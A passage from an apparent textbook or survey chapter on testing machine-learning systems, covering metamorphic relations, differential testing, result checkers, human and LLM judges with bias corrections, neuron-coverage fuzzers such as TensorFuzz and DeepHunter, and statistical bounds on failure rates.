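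*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that testers usually guess relations, mine them from existing material or collect them from crowds, so the relations may be wrong. It describes mathematical optimisation as a rare field with an endless supply of provable relations. For example, if a program finds a delivery company's cheapest plan and the tester then forbids one route, the new cheapest plan can't cost less than the old one.

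Other relations are reliable because the change to the input preserves its content. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) changes only the file format of documents to test services that process them with language models. If the conversion preserves the text and layout, a summary of a contract shouldn't depend on whether the contract is a PDF or a Word file.

### Tolerances

Even the sine relation needs a tolerance, because computers round their results. The tolerance must be large enough to allow for rounding but small enough to catch real faults. With a tolerance of 0.01, the faulty sine formula fails at x = 1 but passes at x = 1.5, where the two results differ by only 0.003. The pass mark of 80 in Zhu and colleagues' face experiment is the same kind of tolerance.

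Comparing free-text answers requires a measure of similarity. LLMorph uses a small language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then compares the lists. By default, two answers count as the same if their similarity is at least 0.8, and as different if it is at most 0.4. Answers with a similarity between these thresholds count as neither, so they violate a relation that requires the same answer and also one that requires a different answer. Cho and colleagues chose the thresholds on a trial set to keep 75 percent of the true alarms.

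The similarity measure often treated two answers as different when they meant the same thing. In question answering, 31 percent of the false alarms occurred because it didn't match "unknown" with another way of saying that the passage gave no answer. It also counted "son" and "successor" as different answers to a question about how Charles I and Charles II were related, though both were correct. Tasks with a fixed set of answers avoid this problem because the program can compare the answers exactly.

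### Answers that vary from run to run

Because of a chatbot's randomness, two answers can differ even if the change to the input had no effect. If a model gives one answer with probability p and another with probability 1 - p, and the altered input doesn't change these probabilities, two single runs disagree with probability

2p(1 - p)

For p = 0.9 this is 18 percent. Zhou and colleagues reduced the randomness by having the models always choose the most likely next token where the provider allowed it, but Zheng and colleagues note that answers can still vary with this setting.

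In Cho and colleagues' baseline, where LLMorph sent the same input again unchanged, 10 percent of the pairs still counted as violations. Changing the capitalisation also gave 10 percent, so there is little sign that it confused the models. Paraphrasing gave 17 percent, which suggests that variation between runs or faulty comparisons of answers caused much of that rate too. These comparisons are rough because the mix of tasks differed, but they show why every such test should include a run with unchanged inputs.

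Cho and colleagues conclude that random variation is not a major concern. They repeated 99,099 tests that had ended in a violation until each had run ten times. Of these, 62 percent violated the relation in at least six of the ten runs, and 28 percent did so in all ten. Many violations were therefore stable, but stable violations weren't more likely to be real. Among the violations checked by hand, 21 percent of the true alarms and 23 percent of the false ones recurred in all ten runs. Rerunning a test doesn't correct a badly altered input, and 46 percent of the false alarms from this cause recurred every time.

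A better test for a system with random outputs compares how often it gives each answer. Suppose a model labels the original review "unfavourable" in 18 of 20 runs and the paraphrase in only 10 of 20. If the paraphrase had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise about 1.4 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions. That is fairly strong evidence of an effect if the tester chose the pair in advance. But a tester who checks 10,000 pairs could expect up to about 140 such gaps by chance, so a large test needs a stricter threshold. This method also needs 40 calls per pair instead of two. Zheng and colleagues describe a tool for testing AI agents, AgentAssay, that can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail", which is useful when the tester can't do enough runs to decide.

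### Relations as a substitute for labels

Terragni argues that people can't label enough inputs to test language models thoroughly. Failures may be rare and depend on small details of wording, so finding them can take millions of inputs. People may also disagree about which answers are correct, and developers who build on an existing model often have no labelled data of their own. A relation, by contrast, can be written once and applied to any number of inputs.

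A person still has to check that the relation holds and read the violations. Language models can suggest relations, but Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 37 software systems in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced plausible but incorrect relations alongside correct ones that people had missed. If 62 percent of violations are real failures, a person has to read about 1.6 reports on average to find one.

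The share of reports that are false alarms is likely to rise as models improve, because a better model gives fewer inconsistent answers but badly altered inputs still cause false alarms. Suppose real failures fell from 11 percent of tests to 1 percent while false alarms stayed at 7 percent. Only about one report in eight would then be real. Reading eight reports to find an error would still be quicker than checking about 50 random answers, the number needed if the model is wrong 2 percent of the time. So metamorphic testing can remain a good way to find failures even when most of its reports are false alarms.

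Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations designed for the system, and running them whenever the model or its instructions change. This is sensible because false alarms from badly altered inputs will mostly appear both before and after the change. With 10,000 independent tests each time, a rise in the violation rate from 18 to 20 percent would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A fall would be harder to interpret, since the new version may be right more often or may just make the same mistakes more consistently. To tell these apart, the tester needs inputs with known answers, and a few hundred are enough to reveal a large change in accuracy.

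## Checking outputs by comparison, by verification and by judgement

A survey posted in August 2026 covers 125 studies that fuzzed AI systems, including the libraries and compilers that models run on, and sorts their test oracles into four types. The most common type, used in 44 studies, is a specification, a rule that the output must obey, such as a safety requirement or a metamorphic relation. Another 35 studies compare several systems or versions, 26 detect crashes, and 25 check for unexpected changes or instability, with some studies using more than one type. The survey has no category for judgement by people or language models, although many testers of chatbots now rely on such judgement.

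### Differential testing

Differential testing runs several systems on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of failure. It is a large-scale version of Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, and testers used it on compilers long before they used it on neural networks.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, combined it with a search for inputs that make networks disagree. They took three networks for each of five tasks, such as classifying photographs or steering a car. The search starts from a seed that all three networks give the same label, c, and goes like this:

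1. Pick one of the networks, j, at random.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the picture x would affect the score below.
3. Change the picture slightly in the direction that raises the score.
4. If network j now disagrees with the others, keep the picture as a test. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The score is

Σ F_k(x)[c] - λ1 × F_j(x)[c] + λ2 × f_n(x), with the sum over all networks k except j

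where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to the label c. Raising the score pushes network j away from the label and holds the others to it. The last term rewards activating a unit n that earlier tests left inactive, which raises neuron coverage. The two λs set how much each part matters.

Pei and colleagues limited the changes to keep the pictures realistic. In most of the image experiments, each step brightened or darkened every pixel by the same amount. In others, they only covered part of the picture or added small black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens.

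From 2,000 seeds, the search found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each of the three photograph classifiers, and between 827 and 1,968 for each of the digit classifiers. One steering network correctly turned left on a picture of a road, but turned right into the guard rail when the picture was slightly darker. Finding a test took less than a second on average on a laptop. The networks are now far out of date, but the study prompted much of the later work on testing neural networks.

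As with SINVAD, the search leads to pictures near the boundaries between labels. Some of these pictures are ambiguous, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that a network is wrong.

### Errors that the systems share

Differential testing misses an error if all the systems give the same wrong answer. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. The three networks they tested for each task were less independent, since all three were trained on the same dataset.

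A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let e1 and e2 be the error rates of two classifiers, b the share of inputs on which both are wrong, and s the share of those on which they give the same wrong answer. Of the inputs on which at least one classifier is wrong, the comparison misses

b × s / (e1 + e2 - b)

Suppose two classifiers choose among ten labels and each is wrong on 10 percent of inputs. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, both are wrong on 1 percent of inputs (b), and they give the same wrong label in 1/9 of those cases (s). The comparison then misses only 0.6 percent of the inputs that at least one classifier gets wrong. If the classifiers learned from similar data, b might be 6 percent and s 60 percent. At least one classifier is then wrong on 14 percent of inputs, and both give the same wrong label on 3.6 percent, so the comparison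 misses 26 percent of the inputs that at least one gets wrong.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this same share for four pairs of language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The share ranged from 2 to 47 percent, so the choice of the second model can make a large difference.

The 60 percent in the example comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Picking wrong options at random would have given 33 percent. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

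Mistakes in the official answers may explain some of this agreement, but they don't seem to be the main cause. When an official answer is wrong, two models that both find the right answer count as sharing an error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities, and the average errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.65 after the influence of extreme values was reduced. An audit found possible mistakes in the official answers to 5.5 percent of the questions, and removing these changed the average error by only about 5 percent.

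With more than two systems, a tester can take the majority's answer as correct, but shared errors weaken this too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A tester who reported every disagreement would therefore miss very few questions that some model got wrong, but couldn't rely on the vote to decide which answer was right.

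Systems trained on different data are more useful for comparison. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on the usual labels and another on a copy with 30 percent of the 9s mislabelled as 1. They generated pictures that the first classifier called 9 and the second called 1, then looked for the most similar training pictures. This identified 95.6 percent of the mislabelled examples.

The search had difficulty finding differences between two networks trained on almost the same data. When the training sets differed by a single picture, it found none within 1,000 steps. When 10,000 of the 60,000 pictures differed, it needed 257 steps on average.

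### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Comparison is unnecessary when a program can check the answer directly. Making a school timetable may take hours of computation, but a short program can quickly confirm that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. (It is much harder to check a claim that no timetable is possible.)

In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave this idea a general form. Let P be a program that is meant to compute a function f. A result checker takes P, an input x and a number k, and must meet two conditions:

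- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 - 2^-k.
- If P(x) is not equal to f(x), the checker rejects with probability at least 1 - 2^-k.

The checker may run P on other inputs. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject. Not counting its calls to P, the checker must also be much faster than P, so it can't solve the problem again in the same way.

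Rūsiņš Freivalds had already published a good example in the 1970s. Suppose a program multiplies two n by n matrices, A and B, and returns C. The test picks a list r of n random zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and rejects C if they differ. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The last entry of C should be 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), and the error goes unnoticed. Of the four possible choices of r, two reveal the mistake.

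The chance of missing an error in one round is at most one half. If C has a wrong entry in some column, changing that column's number in r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so at most one of the two values can hide the error. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong matrix is at most about one in a million, and a correct matrix always passes.

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method needs a billion multiplications. Each round of the test needs about 3 million, so 20 rounds need about 6 percent as many. The test could check the matrix multiplications inside a neural network, although it would need a tolerance, as the sine relation did. A network could pass and still give a wrong answer, because the test would check only its arithmetic.

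### Checked proofs and executed code

Language models now produce many answers that a program can check, such as mathematical proofs written for the proof assistant Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program at its centre, checks whether every step follows from the rules. The check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof, so a tester can ask for thousands of proofs without knowing any of them in advance.

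The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not mean the same as the original question in English. In Lean, for example, 3 - 5 equals 0 if both numbers are natural numbers, so a statement with a subtraction may be easier to prove than its author intended. A rejected proof also doesn't show that the statement is false.

A tester can check code written by a model by running it. This is weaker than checking a proof because it covers only the inputs that the tester tries. Suppose a model writes a leap-year function that accepts every year divisible by 4. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so testing it on recent years will never reveal the fault. It is wrong for three years in the full 400-year cycle. Comparing it with a reliable calendar program on 100 random years from that cycle would expose the fault about 53 percent of the time. The inputs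 to such code are often simple numbers or lists, so ordinary random testing works well again.

Recognising a face has no such shortcut. To check that a photograph shows Anna, a program has to compare the face with Anna's, which is what the recogniser was already doing. A stronger recogniser might make fewer mistakes, but comparing the two would be differential testing, with the same risk of shared errors.

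A summary lies in between. A program can check its length and whether every number in it also appears in the original. But a summary of the Swiss zoo's ticket rules that left out the birthday condition would pass both checks. To notice the omission, the checker has to understand the rules and decide what matters to a visitor.

### People as the oracle

People can judge faces and summaries, but slowly. If two people each spend 30 seconds on each of 100,000 outputs, they need about 1,670 hours in total, or ten months of full-time work for one person.

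People also disagree, and how much depends on what they are judging. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, studied models that answer questions about pictures they haven't seen, the behaviour described in *MIRAGE*. They gave versions of a model questions with a blank or wrong picture, and two people sorted 420 of the replies into four groups:

- The reply answers as if the right picture were there, which counts as a failure.
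- It acknowledges the problem.
- It describes the picture that is actually there.
- It is unreadable or empty.

The two people disagreed on 99 replies, or 24 percent, and a third person decided those. They disagreed on 13 of the 140 replies about blank pictures, but on 46 of the 140 about wrong pictures of the right general kind, such as a different chest X-ray. Disagreement is probably less common for ordinary replies, because the sample deliberately included many difficult cases.

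Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Here the observed agreement was 0.764. The agreement expected by chance, given how often each person used each label, was about 0.34, so κ was 0.64. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

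Testers can't show that an automatic judge is much more accurate than the human labels they test it against. Before labelling thousands of outputs, a tester should therefore have two people label a few hundred and discuss where they differ. If they can't agree on what counts as a failure, the labelling instructions probably need more work.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether another system's output is acceptable. It costs far less than a human judge and can check outputs as fast as a fuzzer generates tests. In the VLTest study, people agreed with about nine in ten of the failures the judge confirmed, but other judges do much worse.

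Ahmed and colleagues' audit, from October 2026, compared LLM judges with the human labels. GPT-5.5 was given the question, a caption of the picture and the reply, while GPT-4o-mini was given only the reply. After adjustment for the difficult cases in the sample, the failure rate was 39 percent according to GPT-5.5, 49 percent according to GPT-4o-mini and 25 percent according to people. Both judges flagged about 96 percent of the failures that people found, but only 60 percent of the replies flagged by GPT-5.5, and 48 percent of those flagged by GPT-4o-mini, were failures according to people.

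Ahmed and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the question and caption. The table shows each judge's agreement with people under two ways of counting unreadable replies.

| Judge | Reported failure rate | κ if unreadable replies are not failures | κ if they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with caption | 39% | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini with caption | 29% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reply only | 49% | 0.47 | 0.65 |

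The figure of 25 percent for people uses the first counting rule. The older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini agreed most closely with people under this rule, while GPT-5.5 did under the other. GPT-5.5 was instructed to count an unreadable reply as a failure, so much of its apparent error came from a different definition rather than from misreading the replies.

Judges can also miss failures. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the correct answers for marking other models. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The method also understated the accuracy of models stronger than the judge, because their correct answers were marked wrong when the judge had answered incorrectly. A judge that assesses a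 reply without first answering the question may behave differently, but it can still share the tested model's misconceptions.

### Correcting the measured failure rate

Let π be the true failure rate, t the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a failure rate of

m = t × π + f × (1 - π)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates:

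π = (m - f) / (t - f)

To estimate t and f, people label a sample of the outputs that the judge has judged. In Ahmed and colleagues' audit, t was 0.957 for GPT-5.5, and the published figures imply that f was about 0.205. The correction turns the reported 0.390 into (0.390 - 0.205) / (0.957 - 0.205) = 0.246. This necessarily matches the rate that people found, because t and f were estimated from the same labels.

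*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the direction of the error depends on the true failure rate. A judge overstates failure rates below f / (f + 1 - t) and understates higher ones. In this audit, the crossover for GPT-5.5 is at 83 percent, so GPT-5.5 would overstate almost any failure rate a tester is likely to meet.

The error is worst when failures are rare. If only 2 percent of outputs failed, this judge would report a failure rate of 22 percent. If the true rate halved to 1 percent, the reported rate would fall only to 21.3 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that, in general, wrongly flagged items cause most of the error for rare events.

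Even a good judge has this problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge deciding whether pairs of review comments were similar recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With those error rates, a judge looking for failures would report a failure rate of 4.9 percent when the true rate was 2 percent. The correction would also be very uncertain, because 3 mistakes in 94 are consistent with a false-positive rate f from about 0.7 to 9 percent. If the judge reported 5 percent, the true rate could be between zero and about 5 percent.

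A human-labelled sample already gives an estimate of the failure rate on its own, so the judge is worthwhile only if it improves on that. Suppose people label 400 randomly chosen outputs, and GPT-5.5, with the same error rates as in the audit, judges a very large number. The usual formulas give these margins of error around a failure rate of 24.6 percent:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.2 points |
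| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±4.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.2 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than the human labels alone because it uses them only to estimate t and f. It ignores how many of the 400 outputs were failures. PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with it, uses that information too:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs - judge's rate in the sample)

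If the judge flags a larger share of all outputs than of the sample, the sample probably contained unusually few failures, and the formula raises the estimate. With λ = 0, the formula uses only the human labels. The best λ in this example is about 0.59, which makes the estimate from 400 labels about as precise as one from 715 labels without a judge.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works when the share of failures differs between the labelled sample and the test. A tester could therefore label extra failures on purpose, or reuse old labels for a new model. But this assumes that t and f stay the same, and Ahmed and colleagues' results show how badly wrong that assumption can be. They audited five versions of one model, which they had trained to match pictures with questions, to decline when the picture was wrong, or both. The last column of the table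 shows the result of applying the same t and f, calculated from all five versions together, to each version.

| Version | People | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 45% | 32% |
| Matching only | 35% | 70% | 65% |
| Declining, then matching | 22% | 51% | 41% |
| Declining only | 15% | 16% | -7% |
| Matching, then declining | 12% | 14% | -9% |

The correction is right on average but wrong for every version, and it gives two of them impossible negative rates. If t was the same throughout, f must have ranged from about 2 percent to 56 percent. The judge also changed the ranking by rating the original model better than the version trained to decline and then match, although people found far fewer failures in that version than in the original. The human rates are uncertain, but even the upper end of that version's 95 percent interval, 11 to 34 percent, is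 well below the judge's 51 percent. The paper's main text says that the human labels preserve the ranking of the five versions, but its appendix shows that they don't.

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it judges. The errors should also be measured again for each new version of a model, since training may change the kinds of replies that the judge gets wrong. The labelled sample must also include outputs that the judge accepted. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checking conversations with an agent that handled customers' transactions reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. When m is zero, the correction gives zero or less whatever the true rate is, so only people reading the accepted conversations could find the failures.

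## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Some testers want to find failures so that developers can fix them, while others want to know how often a system will fail once people use it. The same tests rarely serve both purposes. For example, the confirmed failures from VLTest don't show how often the tested models answer ordinary questions wrongly, because the search targeted inputs that would make the models fail.

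To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs inputs drawn at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use. For a passport gate, that means the pictures its camera takes of travellers, with the usual mix of ages, glasses and bad lighting. Such a sample is a poor way to find rare failures. If the gate misidentifies one traveller in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 travellers has a 90 percent chance of containing no failures.

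### Neuron coverage

Fuzzers such as AFL keep inputs that reach new code. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain that this works badly for neural networks because they often run the same lines of code whatever the input, and only the numbers change. A network consists of layers of units, or neurons, and each unit calculates a number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer.

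In the DeepXplore study, Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting units instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test activates beyond a threshold:

NC(T) = |{n in N : act(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of units, T is the set of test inputs, act(n, x) is the activation of unit n on input x, and t is the threshold. Suppose a network has four units and a tester runs three inputs:

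| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, input A covers unit 1 and input B adds unit 2, so coverage rises from 25 to 50 percent. Input C activates only unit 2, so it adds no coverage and a fuzzer would discard it, even though no earlier input had activated unit 2 without unit 1. With a threshold of 0.25, the same three inputs cover all four units.

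Researchers soon proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records the range of each unit's activations on the training data, divides the range into k sections, and calculates the share of all sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts activations above or below the training range. Top-k coverage counts the units that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

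### TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow's tool avoids counting units separately. It treats a network's activations as a point in space and keeps an input if its point lies far from those of all the stored inputs. In the example above, C is about 0.56 away from B and 1.17 away from A, so a fuzzer with a minimum distance of 0.5 would keep it. TensorFuzz works like this:

1. Pick a stored input, favouring recent ones.
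2. Mutate it, by adding random noise to a picture or by deleting, inserting or replacing a character in a text.
3. Run the network and read the activations, often only those of the last layer or the one before it.
4. Find the nearest stored point, using a fast approximate search. If it is further away than the minimum distance, store the new input.
5. Report the input if it causes the kind of failure that the tester is looking for.

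One such failure is a numerical error that produces NaN ("not a number"), the value computers return for undefined calculations such as zero divided by zero. If a classifier returns NaN, something is wrong with the calculation whatever the picture shows, so the tester doesn't need a valid input or a label to detect it.

To test this, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless formula that could produce NaN. The classifier was 98 percent accurate, and no MNIST image triggered the error. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while a random search, also run ten times with 100,000 samples, never did.

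They also compared a digit classifier with a copy whose numbers they had cut from 32 bits to 16, a common way to save memory. The two agreed on all 10,000 test pictures. For 70 percent of the seeds, TensorFuzz found a nearby picture on which the classifiers disagreed, while a random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements. They then fuzzed a small language model trained on Shakespeare, looking for starting texts that would make it produce any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz made the model produce six of the words, and random search made it produce one.

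All three results favour guidance, but the networks were small, the last comparison used only one run of each method, and the NaN fault was planted. Odena and Goodfellow also give few details of the random search. If it mutated only the original seeds, TensorFuzz may have done better partly because it could mutate inputs it had already mutated, and so move further from the seeds.

### DeepHunter

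Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, also counted units, trying six ways of doing so. Their fuzzer changes a picture's brightness, contrast, blur or noise, or moves, scales, shears or rotates it. It applies at most one of these last four geometric changes to any picture, because repeating them tends to make pictures meaningless. It also requires either that few pixels change or that no pixel changes by much. DeepHunter reports a failure if the classifier's output for the changed picture differs from its output for the seed.

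The fuzzer ran for 24 hours with each measure on each of seven image classifiers. The table gives the average coverage before and after fuzzing, and the total number of failures.

| Measure | Coverage by seeds | Coverage after fuzzing | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Boundary, upper side only | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
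| Top-k | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k (least active units) | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

The measure with the largest rise in coverage led to fewer failures than four of the others, and the one with the smallest rise led to the most. The measures count different things, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but these results show no sign that a larger rise in coverage leads to finding more failures.

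Neuron coverage could even hinder the search for failures. On the network ResNet-20, it led to no failures, while the other measures led to between 6,100 and 7,900. After 24 batches of pictures, no mutation activated a new unit, so the fuzzer stopped storing mutants. It could then only apply single changes to the pictures it already had, and Xie and colleagues had deliberately kept single changes mild.

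### The evidence against coverage

Studies disagree about how hard it is to reach full neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues found that the 10,000 MNIST test pictures together covered between 57.7 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in each of three classifiers of handwritten digits. Odena and Goodfellow cite another study in which 25 random pictures covered nearly all of them. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) reports that two well-chosen pictures covered every neuron in LeNet-1, a very small digit classifier. Ten random pictures covered only 30.5 percent on average across LeNet-1 and two similar networks. DeepHunter covered 31.3 percent of LeNet-1 after a day.

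Much of the variation probably comes from the threshold, which Sekhon set to zero, and from how each program scales the activations. A coverage figure therefore means little without these details. Full coverage is also no reason to stop testing, since Sekhon still found many failures after reaching it.

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) noticed a flaw in the early evidence for coverage. Researchers had added adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool a model) to an ordinary test set and found that coverage rose, but it might have risen because the set was bigger. In one check, 5,000 ordinary pictures reached 58.5 percent k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial pictures raised this to 63.8 percent, while adding 5,000 more ordinary pictures instead raised it to 64.5 percent.

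They then compared test sets of equal size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs) for nine combinations of dataset and model. Five measures that count units generally didn't correlate even moderately with the share of inputs that caused errors. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about how well networks withstand adversarial inputs.

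These studies test whether coverage is a good sign of a thorough test set. Even if it isn't, it could still be useful for guiding a search. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) tested this use more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*. They mutated photographs of crowds, collected those on which a person detector did much worse than before, and retrained the detector on them. Retraining improved its score by between 26 and 64 percent on average, depending on the kind of disturbance. They detected no improvement from keeping only mutants that also raised coverage. They also cite an earlier study in which a search found fewer tests when it also optimized for neuron coverage.

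A plausible explanation for these results is that a network's mistakes usually come from many units acting together, so activating each unit at least once doesn't test the network's decisions. In an ordinary program, by contrast, a fault sits in particular lines, and a test must run those lines to reveal it.

### Surprise and decision paths

Defenders of coverage have responded with measures closer to what a network has learned. Surprise coverage is based on how much a network's activations for an input differ from its activations for the training data. The tester divides the range of this difference into sections and counts how many the tests reach. In the equal-size comparison by Chen and colleagues, one version of surprise coverage had at least a moderate correlation with errors for more than half of the nine combinations. But this version was unstable, and it has settings that nobody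 knows how to choose for a new model.

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from the score of the label a network chose and divides the credit for it among the units in the previous layer, then repeats this layer by layer. The units with the most credit form a path. *NPC* groups the paths of the training examples and measures how far each test input's path departs from the typical path of its group. Switching off the units on a path changed 98.9 percent of the predictions on average, so the paths matter to the network's decisions. One version of the measure rose with the number of natural errors in test sets of equal size.

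Sekhon proposed counting the combinations of on and off that occur in groups of three units, two in one layer and one in the next. Ten random pictures covered only 8.9 percent of these combinations. Counting combinations makes the measure harder to satisfy, but that doesn't mean the measure is related to failures.

A good measure could also help a tester who has many unlabelled inputs, and can label only some, choose which ones to label. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, the 2025 survey, reports two comparisons in which choosing the inputs on which the model was least certain worked better than choosing by coverage. In a third, a form of surprise coverage worked better than both methods.

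### Guided and random search at equal cost

Guidance costs time, because the fuzzer has to read the activations and compare them with what it has stored. For a given budget,

failures found = budget × share of tests that fail / cost per test

A guided search is worthwhile only if it raises the share of failing tests by a larger factor than it raises the effort per test. If guidance doubles that effort and failures are common, the gain can easily disappear. For example, if the grammar-based tool OGMA took twice as much effort per test as random sentences, its advantage would clearly justify the extra effort only when errors were rare.

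Searches guided by the model's output, such as latent-space searches, have the clearest advantage over random choice. There is much less evidence that coverage guidance helps. TensorFuzz beat random search with the same number of mutations, but it used distances between activations rather than neuron coverage. The 2025 survey lists 36 studies that counted the failures their generators found, but only eight that examined what coverage guidance contributed. It concludes that the effect of this guidance has not been studied enough, and that methods that calculate how to change each pixel to cause an error find more errors than coverage-guided methods.

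*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) redesigned the whole fuzzing loop to handle many pictures at once on a graphics processor. On traffic signs, the fuzzer found about 75,000 pictures that changed the classifier's answer, compared with about 19,000 for a version that handled one picture at a time. Both versions reached 100 percent neuron coverage, so coverage can't explain the difference. Zhang and Sui attribute it mainly to running about five times as many tests per second. They kept neuron coverage as part of the guidance but did not test the fuzzer without it.

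The 75,000 failures came from fewer than 50 starting pictures, about 1,700 per picture. The published speed implies that nearly every test in the run produced a failure. The fuzzer strongly favours inputs that have already caused a failure, and a slight change to such an input usually causes another. A count like this is a reasonable way to compare two fuzzers on the same task, but it does not measure how often a driver-assistance system would misread a sign.

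### When no test fails

Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from the operational profile and the system handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 - p)^n

The failure rate could still be above zero, but a high rate would make a clean run very unlikely. To find the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

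p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 - p) is close to -p when p is small, and ln(20) is 2.996. With 100 tests and no failures, the exact bound is 2.95 percent and the rule gives 3 percent.

To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure. At one test per second, this takes 35 days. If a person has to check each output and needs 30 seconds, it takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Even with a failure rate below one in a million, a service that answers 10 million questions a day could still fail up to ten times a day.

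One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If the developers fix the fault, the tester can't remove the failure from the count and claim 3/n again. The repaired system needs new tests because the developers now know the old ones.

The rule also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). For the metamorphic relations that Cho and colleagues tested, s was about 0.27, so n tests with no detected failures would bound the failure rate at about 11/n instead of 3/n.

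### Tests from a mutator or generator

The rule of three doesn't hold when a tester makes 3 million photographs from a few thousand seeds instead of collecting real ones, because variants of the same seed aren't independent tests. If all variants of a seed pass or fail together, 10,000 pictures made from 100 seeds give an upper bound of 3 percent on the failure rate, rather than 0.03 percent.

Generated inputs also come from the wrong distribution. Suppose 2 percent of a gate's travellers are over 80, and the recogniser fails on one in 20 of them and on nobody else. It then fails on one traveller in 1,000. If the generator never produces faces of people over 80, a million generated tests will all pass. The rule of three would then give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a million, which is over 300 times too low.

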